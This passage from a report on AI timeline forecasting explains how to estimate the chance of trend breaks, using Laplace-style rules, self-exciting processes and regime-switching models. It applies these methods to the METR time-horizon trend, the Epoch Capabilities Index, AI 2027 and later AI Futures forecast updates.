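Davidson based the value of 300 on loose comparisons, such as how long scientific fields have taken to reach ambitious goals. He considers anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable, which gives a probability of between 1% and 9% by 2036. Treating increases in computing power as trials raises the probability to 15%, because companies were expected to add so much computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% for plausible inputs. He deliberately left out how capable AI systems had become, so these figures are a starting point rather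 than a current forecast.

The same method works for breaks. Its main advantage is that the forecaster has to state the starting assumption. When few breaks have been observed, though, that assumption determines most of the answer, which is the method's main weakness.

For events that can happen at any moment, Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, remove the need to choose between months and years. Their example is a region with no earthquakes in ten years. Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another decade without one if a trial is a decade, but 52% if it is a year. Their version gives 50% regardless of the unit:

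$$P(\text{no event in the next } t \text{ years}) = \left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-(S+1)}$$

Here *S* is the number of events in the past *T* years, and the added 1 is again an imaginary event. If the forecaster starts the period at the first known event, that event does not count towards *S*, because the period was chosen to include it. The formula assumes that events arrive independently at a constant rate. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it overestimates the rate when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

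### The age of a trend

The simplest rule uses only how long a trend has lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies it to people who predict that AI progress will soon level off. The post dates the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then

$$1 - \frac{7}{7+2} = \frac{2}{9} \approx 22\%$$

This is the formula above with *S* = 0. Astral Codex Ten derives it from Lindy's law, the idea that things that have lasted a long time tend to last a long time more. It recommends the formula only when nobody understands what drives the trend.

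The post says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average". This is true of the median, but the mean is infinite under this formula. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that if the mean remaining life is proportional to age, lifetimes follow a steeper power law. If the trend's mean remaining life is seven years, its chance of lasting two more years is (7/9)², or about 60%, so the chance of a break in that time is about 40% instead of 22%.

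The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott defended the 22% version by assuming that an observer arrives at a random moment in a thing's life. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) argues that the usual derivations are flawed because this assumption describes many observers of many things before anyone knows their ages. It does not justify a prediction for one thing whose age is known, because that prediction also depends on how long such things tend to last.

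Caves's earlier paper with the same main title, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, shows that Gott's rule is equivalent to a death rate of one divided by the age. Under the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a death rate of about 14% a year, and a fourteen-year-old one about 7%. The rule doesn't fit human lives, since it would have given Gott, then 46, a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

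AI trends may also have a natural time scale. If progress requires spending on training to triple every year, spending would grow almost 2,200-fold in seven more years, which no economy could support. Forecasters should therefore expect a slowdown sooner than they would from the trend's age alone, unless other improvements make up for the missing spending.

The rule also needs a starting date, and choosing one means deciding which earlier changes were breaks.

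| Start of the current trend | Age in late 2026 | Chance of a break within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, as in Astral Codex Ten | 7 years | 22% |
| April 2024, Epoch AI's estimated bend | 2.6 years | 43% |
| October 2025, the reported change at Anthropic | 1.1 years | 65% |

Every newly recognised break makes the current trend younger and therefore, by this rule, more fragile.

### Counting breaks in AI

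AI's own history offers a more relevant count, but a short one. Take deep learning in 2012, transformers in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. Starting the period with deep learning leaves two events in 14 years, plus the imaginary one. The chance of another within two years is

$$1-\left(1+\tfrac{2}{14}\right)^{-3} \approx 33\%$$

Small changes to the list move this figure a long way.

| Events admitted | Period | Chance of another within two years |
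|---|---|---|
| 2012, 2017 and 2024 | Since 2012 | 33% |
| Without transformers | Since 2012 | 23% |
| With neural machine translation (2014) and GPT-3 (2020) | Since 2012 | 49% |
| 2012, 2017 and 2024 | Since 1956 | 11% |
| Only the ECI's change of pace in 2024 | Since December 2021 | 49% |
| The same, with Anthropic's change as a second break | Since December 2021 | 64% |

The rate in the row that starts in 1956 is too low for most purposes, because it covers all 70 years but omits older changes of method, such as the expert systems of the 1980s. The rate in the last row is probably too high, because the reported change at Anthropic has not clearly altered the industry's trend.

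The first four rows count paradigm shifts, which do not always break a measured trend. If only one in three did, the 33% in the first row would fall to about 13%. The 13% would not include breaks with other causes, such as a sudden change in spending.

The fifth row counts breaks in a measured trend directly, and the evidence that a break occurred in 2024 is fairly good. But the row includes only one event in five years, so the imaginary event affects the estimate as much as the real one. Removing the imaginary event lowers the chance from 49% to 29%.

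These counts support only a rough estimate, between 10% and 50%, of the chance of a change on the scale of 2024 over two years. AI Impacts' yearly rate would give 0.2% over the same period, but it covers only jumps worth at least a century of progress. Much of the gap between the estimates therefore comes from different definitions of a break, so a forecaster has to decide what size of change to count before choosing a rate.

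## How a single shock can change the base rate

The counts in the previous section assume that breaks arrive independently, so the reasoning models of 2024 had no effect on when the next break would come. But a shock, meaning any event large enough to disturb a trend, can change a forecast in three ways:

- It can be evidence about a rate that has not changed. A forecaster who thought breaks were rare learns that they are probably more common.
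- It can change the growth rate, so that the measure rises faster or more slowly from then on.
- It can change the chance of further shocks, for example by attracting people who then look for the next advance.

### Learning about a fixed rate

Suppose a forecaster has counted two breaks in 12 years and believes that they arrive at random at a fixed but unknown rate. A convenient way to describe this belief is a gamma distribution, a spread over possible rates with two settings, a number of breaks *a* and a number of years *b*. New evidence simply adds to both:

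$$\text{mean rate} = \frac{a}{b}, \qquad (a,\,b) \rightarrow (a + \text{new breaks},\; b + \text{new years})$$

The mean starts at 2/12, or 0.17 breaks a year, if we leave out the imaginary event that the previous section's rule adds. It rises to 3/13, or 0.23, if another break comes in the next year, and falls to 2/13, or 0.15, if none does.

Only the forecaster's belief about the rate has changed, and it is still imprecise. The 90% range runs from 0.03 to 0.40 breaks per year before the new break and from 0.06 to 0.48 after it. With a longer record, the estimate would have moved less. Ten breaks in 60 years also give a mean of 0.17, but one more break in the next year raises it only to 0.18. A single shock therefore changes the estimate most in a field with a short history, such as AI.

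### Shocks that trigger further shocks

An earthquake raises the chance of another one nearby for a while. Statisticians describe such events with a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process. Its uses include earthquake aftershocks and financial trading, as *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) describes, and even episodes of pain in sickle cell disease, the subject of *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026). In the most common version, the rate at time *t* is

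$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \alpha\, e^{-\beta\,(t - t_i)}$$

Here *μ* is the background rate, *α* is the amount that each past shock adds, and *β* sets how fast that addition fades. If *μ* is 0.17 a year (one in six), *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 1 per year, one shock after a long quiet period raises the rate to 0.67. The table assumes that no other shocks follow, and compares this rate with the estimate of a forecaster who treats the rate as fixed and uses the same shock only to update that estimate.

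| Years since the shock | Self-exciting rate | Estimate of a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The chance of at least one more shock within a year is 38% in the self-exciting process and 20% for the forecaster learning about a fixed rate.

Each shock in this example directly triggers an average of *α*/*β* = 0.5 further shocks. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) calls this number the branching ratio, *n*, and points out that it is also the share of all shocks that earlier ones triggered. The triggered shocks trigger others in turn, so one spontaneous shock leads to a family of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two shocks in total. The long-run average rate is therefore twice the background:

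$$\bar{\lambda} = \frac{\mu}{1-n} = \frac{0.17}{1-0.5} \approx 0.33$$

The average grows quickly as the branching ratio *n* approaches 1. With the same background rate, it is 0.83 a year at a ratio of 0.8 and 3.3 a year at 0.95. At 1, each shock triggers one more on average, and no stable long-run rate exists. Above 1, a single shock can start a chain that never ends, though many chains still die out by chance. At a ratio of 1.2, about 31% never end. In practice, money, researchers or discoveries would eventually run short, which would bring the ratio back down.

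If the rate of 0.17 comes from counting past breaks, it already includes any that earlier breaks triggered, so adding triggered shocks to it would count them twice. With a branching ratio of 0.5, the background rate would be only 0.08, and the rate just after a shock would be 0.58.

AI's short history gives little support for triggering this strong. The paradigm shifts of 2012, 2017 and 2024 came about five and seven years apart. A constant rate of 0.17 per year fits these two gaps almost four times as well as a self-exciting process with the same average, because a boost that fades within a few years should produce shifts closer together. Two gaps are very little data, though, and a list that included neural machine translation in 2014 and GPT-3 in 2020 would look more clustered. Even clear clustering would not prove that one shock triggers another, because investment might have raised the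 background rate of every kind of advance for several years.

### One break or many permanent shocks

A shock that changes the level or the growth rate makes it harder to choose between two models from earlier in this report, the stable line and the random walk. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that a stable line with a single break can be mistaken for a random walk, in which every shock has a permanent effect. Standard tests start by assuming a random walk (economists say the series has a "unit root") and reject it if the data return reliably enough to a line. When the data scatter around a line that broke once, these tests fail to reject the random walk, even with more data.

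In a hypothetical example, an index rises by exactly 2 points a quarter for five years, except for one quarter in which it jumps by an extra 10. A random walk fitted to this data has an average gain of 2.5 points a quarter with a standard deviation of 2.2, so its forecast for three years ahead is a gain of 30 points with a standard deviation of 7.7. A forecaster who recognises the single jump would instead predict a gain of 24 points with a standard deviation of zero. The random walk replaces the one jump with shocks every quarter that are as likely to be negative as positive, while the second forecast leaves out any chance of another jump.

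Perron applied his method to 14 long series on the US economy, such as output, prices and wages. The economists Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser had found a random walk in 13 of them. Perron allowed for one sudden drop at the crash of 1929 and rejected the random walk for 11 of the 14. For quarterly output after the Second World War, he allowed for slower growth after the 1973 oil shock and again rejected the random walk. He concluded that only these two shocks had lasting effects.

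The main objection is that Perron picked the break dates already knowing what had happened. According to a survey by Byrne and Perman (2006), *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks*, later researchers let a program search for the date and used stricter thresholds to allow for the search. Of the 13 series other than unemployment, Perron had rejected the random walk for 10, but the first such search rejected it for only 3. A version with two breaks rejected it for 5. As the number of breaks increases, a line with breaks becomes harder to distinguish from a random walk, because a random walk is the same as a line with a new level shift in every period.

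### Switching between growth rates

Perron treated 1929 and 1973 as events from outside the model. That may be adequate for describing the past, but a forecaster also needs the probability of another such event. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) proposed a way to include it, by modelling an economy that switches at random between regimes with different growth rates. Nobody observes the regime directly, so the method infers the probability of each regime from the data.

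The model's estimates for postwar US output show repeated switches between growth and contraction, with a typical recession permanently lowering output by 3%. This conflicts with Perron's conclusion that only the oil shock had a lasting effect in that period. The disagreement shows how much conclusions about lasting effects depend on the kinds of change a model allows.

Resetting a model's constant after a break may make its forecasts accurate again, but nobody could have known the date of the break in advance. Hamilton (2005) therefore argues in *Regime-Switching Models* that a complete model has to include the probability of the change itself. In the simplest version, each regime has a fixed chance of lasting another period. A break is permanent if the new regime's chance is 100%, but Hamilton considers it prudent to allow for a change back.

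Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by either 8 or 15 points a year, roughly the rates before and after spring 2024. Each pace has an 80% chance of lasting into the next year, and the coming year is a fast one. If the fast pace were permanent, the index would gain 60 points in four years. If the pace can switch, the expected gain is about 54 points. The difference is equal to about five months of progress at the fast pace.

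Disappointing news also changes the model's probabilities only moderately. A forecaster starts a year 80% sure that the index is still rising at the fast pace of 15 points a year. One-year gains have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the index gains 10. This result is more likely under the slow pace, but the fast pace was more probable beforehand, so its probability falls only to 67%.

The 80% in this example is a guess, and AI's history cannot supply a better figure. Hamilton warns that the probability of a switch is hard to estimate well from a series with few switches, and the ECI contains one well-documented switch. Recessions also recur, whereas AI progress may move to a pace it has never had before, and a model with two known regimes assigns that zero probability.

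### Growth modes in economic history

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2000), examines much larger changes in the pace of growth. It fits estimates of world output over two million years with three exponential growth modes, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and about a hundred times as fast as in the mode before. Hanson writes that this "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within a century. If an industrial economy doubles every 15 years, one growing a hundred times as fast would double in about eight weeks.

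A factor of a few hundred is about eight doublings. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, a faster mode ends sooner, so a change in the growth rate also changes the yearly chance of another break. The same could be true of AI. If the time-horizon trend broke once every ten doublings on average, there would be 0.17 breaks a year with a seven-month doubling time and 0.30 with a four-month doubling time.

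But Hanson's pattern contains only two transitions. Its early part also depends on rough figures, because Hanson used a history that joins output data to older population estimates, which he then adjusted for prehistoric times. A single process that speeds up as the economy grows might also fit such data.

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity, the output obtained from given amounts of labour and capital, rises in steps of roughly constant size rather than exponentially, and that the steps became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the steps and finds that professional forecasts also fit it. These findings undermine the idea that each new period multiplies the growth rate by a hundred. Their force is limited, because productivity is only one part of world output and Philippon's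 account also has long steady periods and rare breaks.

### Money, researchers and a new quantity to scale

A success in AI can speed up later progress by attracting money and people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates of how fast these inputs have grown. Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing power and data to improve the models further. Investors provide much of the money before any revenue arrives, so a striking result can raise spending quickly, and a disappointing one could cut it just as fast.

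These inputs can have a large effect without any help from AI systems. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{speed of research} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power})^{0.45}$$

If computing power triples every year, research input grows about 1.6-fold a year even when the staff and their tools stay the same. Part of that growth only offsets the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

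A success can also reveal a new quantity to scale. Before the first reasoning models, companies spent little of their training compute on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part much faster than the total. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows 40-fold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than the total. Some forecasters therefore expect the faster pace since 2024 to be temporary.

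In one forecast of this kind from early 2026, the doubling time of time horizons returns from about 3.5 months to 7 months by the end of that year or in 2027. Even then, the temporary change in slope would leave a permanent upward shift in level. Two years of 3.5-month doublings make time horizons about ten times as long as two years of 7-month doublings would, a lead equal to two extra years of progress at the old pace.

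No slowdown was visible by November 2026, when the latest reported doubling time was still about 3.6 months. Reinforcement learning may not yet have reached its limit, or another source of progress may have taken over. It must reach a limit eventually, because spending on it cannot grow faster than total spending forever. When that happens depends on how much companies already spend on reinforcement learning, and Cunningham and colleagues note that data on this are scarce.

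### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

AI systems can also speed up the research that produces their successors, and METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to such assistance. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. They follow an improvement around the loop and multiply three quantities:

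$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{growth in efficiency}}{\text{growth in research effort}}}_{\approx\,1} \times \underbrace{\text{research effort gained per ECI point}}_{\text{unknown}} \times \underbrace{\text{ECI points gained from efficiency}}_{\approx\,6.5} > 1$$

Efficiency here means how little training compute a given level of ability requires. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, which implies that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

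Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency leads to a further increase by a factor of only about 1.5, so each round of improvement is weaker than the last.

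A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. The product of the three quantities is about 0.56, and the rounds add up as in the self-exciting process. If the quantities stay constant, progress settles at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the pace that growth in outside inputs alone would produce. METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about 1.9 times as fast is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade without more staff and computing power.

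The conclusion that the loop is below the threshold is fragile, because the tripling of efficiency covers only pretraining and Cunningham and colleagues list higher estimates for the whole training process.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. But staff probably overstate their productivity. Even if the fourfold gain is accurate, it shrinks to about 5% per point with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, which is below every threshold in the table. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort grew faster without a matching rise in efficiency, the threshold would be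 higher.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. Their calculation leaves out the feedback loop through revenue and computing power. Including that loop would make a self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach.

Even a loop above the threshold might produce only a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. If that process came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Other improvements have low ceilings, because software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and less with designing new model architectures. If so, the loop would raise the growth rate more than it would raise the chance of a new paradigm.

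Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold of 1 for a "recursive reproduction number", the research productivity that an improvement returns divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. More computing power can speed up progress without changing this ratio, so rapid progress does not show that the self-improvement loop sustains itself. The loop could also be self-sustaining while progress is slow, because the effect may be small at first. The ratio can fall below 1 again as the remaining improvements become harder to find.

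Burtsev adds that an industry can cross the threshold before any company does. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 further improvements at that company and, through published research, hiring or shared tools, 0.5 at the other. Each company alone is below the threshold, but together they produce 1.1 improvements for each initial one. Measurements at Anthropic alone could therefore miss part of the loop. Burtsev's model does not estimate the current ratio.

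### What to do with old data after a break

A break leaves a forecaster with many scores from the old process and few from the new one. Using only the new scores avoids outdated information but makes the estimate noisier.

Suppose an index gained an average of 2 points a quarter for three years and has moved at a new pace for the year since. Each quarter's gain has a standard deviation of 2 points. The table gives the typical error in the estimated pace, in points a quarter, for a large break, a small break and a false alarm.

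| Data used | Pace rose from 2 to 4 | Pace rose from 2 to 3 | Pace stayed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 quarters equally | 1.58 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Only the last 4 quarters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The last 5 quarters | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 80% new average, 20% old average | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| All quarters, each weighted 20% less than the next | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Discarding all the old data improves the estimate only if the break was large. After the small break, it gives a worse estimate than ignoring the break, and after a false alarm it doubles the error. The econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann found that including some data from before a break can improve a forecast. Giving older data gradually less weight has another advantage, because the forecaster doesn't need to know when the break happened.

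After a level shift, forecasters can keep the old slope and move the line. Michael Clements and David Hendry have written about this method, called intercept correction. The forecaster adds the latest residual to the next forecast, which removes the shift but also adds that residual's scatter. On the ECI, individual models scatter around the trend by about 2.9 points. After a jump of 4.7 points, as large as the one that came with reasoning models, the correction reduces the typical error for the next model from 5.5 points to 4.1. Averaging the residuals of four models released after the jump reduces it to 3.2. If there was no jump, correcting by a single residual raises the error from 2.9 points to 4.1.

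Intercept correction works less well after a change of slope. If the pace rises from 8 to 15 points a year, a corrected forecast starts from the right level but is 7 points too low a year later. Correcting it again with each new model keeps short-term forecasts accurate, but forecasting a milestone several years away requires a new estimate of the slope.

Scores from before a change of pace remain useful for other parts of the forecast. The change does not necessarily affect how far individual models scatter around the trend line, so earlier residuals can still help set the width of the forecast interval. The older scores are also the only record of how often the pace has changed before.

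## Putting variation and breaks into one timeline estimate

A forecaster can allow for breaks by making several forecasts, one in which the trend holds and one for each way it might change, and weighting each by its probability. Statisticians call the combined distribution a mixture:

$$P(T \le t) = p_0\,F_0(t) + p_1\,F_1(t) + \dots + p_n\,F_n(t), \qquad p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_n = 1$$

Here *T* is the time until the milestone, and *F*₀(*t*) is the chance of reaching it by time *t* if the trend holds. Each other *F* is the same chance under one kind of break, and the *p*s are the weights. *F*₀ comes mostly from past scores, while the weights come mostly from judgement because AI's history contains few breaks.

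### A working month, with breaks

The earlier calculation estimated when the time horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of human work, starting from 12 hours in February 2026. The forecaster could now add a 15% chance that the slope doubles at the start and a 15% chance that it halves. Doubling the slope halves the wait and its errors, while halving the slope doubles them.

| Scenario | Weight | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Standard deviation |
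|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 70% | 4 months | 15.2 months | 3.6 months |
| Slope doubles | 15% | 2 months | 7.6 months | 1.8 months |
| Slope halves | 15% | 8 months | 30.4 months | 7.3 months |

The chance of reaching 167 hours within eight months is then

$$0.70 \times 0.02 + 0.15 \times 0.59 + 0.15 \times 0.00 \approx 0.10$$

so eight months is the lower end of the 80% range. The same calculation puts the upper end at 27 months. Without breaks, the range was 11 to 20 months. The median stays near 15 months, because the two breaks have equal weight on either side of it. The mean rises from 15.2 to 16.3 months, since halving the slope adds 15 months and doubling it saves fewer than 8.

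Other weights give quite different ranges:

| Weight on a doubled slope | Weight on a halved slope | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 15 months | 11 to 20 months |
| 5% | 5% | 15 months | 10 to 21 months |
| 15% | 15% | 15 months | 8 to 27 months |
| 25% | 25% | 15 months | 7 to 32 months |
| 30% | 5% | 13 months | 7 to 20 months |
| 5% | 30% | 17 months | 10 to 34 months |

The upper end is the 90th percentile, so a slow scenario with a weight of 5% hardly moves it. Once that weight passes 10%, the 90th percentile falls inside the slow scenario. Raising both weights from 5% to 15% adds about six months to the upper end, which is more than the distance from the median to the upper end when there is no break.

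A forecaster can't choose between these rows by fitting a model to the scores. Counts of past breaks suggested a 10% to 50% chance of a break over two years, and every row except the first has a total within that range. The counts are even less help in estimating the direction of a break. The forecaster also has to choose when the break happens. If the slope changes after six months instead of immediately, the central dates under the two breaks move from 7.6 and 30.4 months to 10.6 and 24.4.

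Forecasters can revise the weights as new scores arrive. By September 2026, a slope that had doubled in February would have produced a time horizon of about 136 hours, an unchanged slope about 40 hours and a halved slope about 22. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a reported time horizon of one working week, which matches the unchanged slope. With allowances for scatter in both models and a 20% error in the slope, this result lowers the weight on a doubled slope from 15% to about 3%, and the weight on a halved slope to about 10%. The new weights apply only to a break in February, and the September score contains no information about a break that began in October.

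### AI 2027 and its accelerating curve

Published forecasts usually deal with breaks less explicitly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario is at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028.

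One of the forecasting models behind the story extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon until it reached the level of a "superhuman coder". A superhuman coder is an AI system as productive as a company would be if its programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth and about 40% to growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

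A curve whose doubling time shrinks by a fixed percentage with each doubling reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

| Target, starting from 12 hours | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One month of human work | 15 months | 13 months |
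| Ten years of human work | 43 months | 27 months |
| Tasks of any length | Never | 40 months |

The shape of the curve matters little for a target of one month of work, but a lot for a much longer one. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, set the threshold for a superhuman coder at ten years of human work, while a colleague set it at six weeks.

The AI Futures Project argues that the curve will accelerate because AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some point. If the premise is right, the curve must eventually bend upwards, but the argument doesn't show whether it has already started to bend or how sharply it will.

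A computational physicist who went through the model's code in 2025 argued that the data could not show which curve was right. Two accelerating curves, each with three fitted numbers, followed METR's scores closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached only a few months of work. Every simulation also started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurement had a wide uncertainty interval. Lifland read a draft of the critique, accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes to the write-up, but still disagreed about method. Others defended the guesswork as unavoidable in forecasts of this kind.

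Later results fit neither simple curve well. METR's original doubling time of 207 days, extended from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, gives about 10 hours for September 2026, a quarter of the reported figure. *AI 2027* predicted much too long a task length, with AI systems completing tasks that take people months by late 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this estimate to about 75%. Dated predictions can be checked this way regardless of how good the model behind them is.

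### The AI Futures model

The group's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), simulates many futures with different inputs. Its milestones include an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all the company's human researchers obsolete. The simulations allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up AI research, and for time horizons that accelerate. The forecasters say that data support only some of the inputs and the rest are intuitive guesses.

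With central inputs, the old model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder. The new one gives December 2031.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI assistance helps less before the milestone | About 2 years later |
| New values for other inputs | About 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments require computing power | About 1 year later |

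AI assistance helps less in the new model, partly because the old model did not account for research getting harder. The old model also had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-up from AI. Fixing these problems changed the forecasters' views more than new data did. The old model's range could not have covered such errors, because all its simulations shared them.

The new model also depends heavily on the assumed trend. Replacing the accelerating time horizon with an exponential one moves Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder five years later, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months makes it 2030. Kokotajlo raised the possibility of modeling new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend's slope changes, which would be close to the mixture above, but left the question open.

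Instead, both forecasters adjusted the results by hand. Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. His 80% range ran from 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030. These adjustments allow for breaks, but they do not separate the time added for a possible break from the time added for doubts about the model.

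The forecasts moved earlier again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder at mid-2028. In August, the AI Futures Project added two methods of estimating the date, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. It combined all three methods as a mixture, and each forecaster chose their own weights.

The coding method extrapolates the speed-up minus one, so that a speed-up of 1 means no effect. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling every five months and full automation at a speed-up of 20:

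$$\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

This leads to spring 2028. With his lower bound for today's speed-up, 1.04, the same formula gives spring 2030.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the three methods gave similar dates. That agreement is weak evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might unconsciously have chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thought the model's range was too narrow, and lowered its estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

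### The November 2026 update

METR's study of Anthropic changed these forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been around 2030. Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029.

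Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI assistance makes current progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They responded by making several simpler extrapolations and by rerunning the model, keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
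|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste (skill in choosing and interpreting experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures model, keeping simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

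The last row needs the most caution. Filtering works well if the model is right and the real world followed one of its rarer paths. If the surprise came from something the model leaves out, the remaining simulations match METR's number for the wrong reasons and may predict the next year badly. Adding one more condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, moves the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

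The input, Anthropic's acceleration, is also uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure had been only 1.3-fold. Attributing 80% of that increase to AI, as METR does, gives a speed-up of 1.24, barely above the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues use for May. The published range is therefore consistent with either a large change since spring or almost none.

Thezvi agrees with the direction of the update, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people who changed their forecasts because of METR's study should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already reporting faster progress.

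Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding about the automation of AI research but objects to extending it to AI that outperforms top experts at everything. Such AI may need slow-to-collect data from other fields. Anyone who already expected this bottleneck has learned little about it from Anthropic. The objection applies more to the 35–65% forecast than to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

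Tadepalli also considers computing power for experiments a likely cause of the acceleration. This is separate from training compute, where METR had ruled out faster growth. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If so, AI assistance contributes less than METR estimated, and the acceleration depends more on whether companies can keep increasing their spending.

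### Starting from the brain or from expert opinion

Earlier forecasters could not extend a trend in AI's performance on long tasks because no one had measured it. Many instead estimated the human brain's computing power and predicted when AI developers would have as much. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 and predicted it for the late 2020s.

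Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system like the brain, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Its median date for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Tom Davidson's later model added the effect of AI on AI research to this approach and gave a median of 2040. Computing power and algorithms improved faster than expected, and with newer data on both, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

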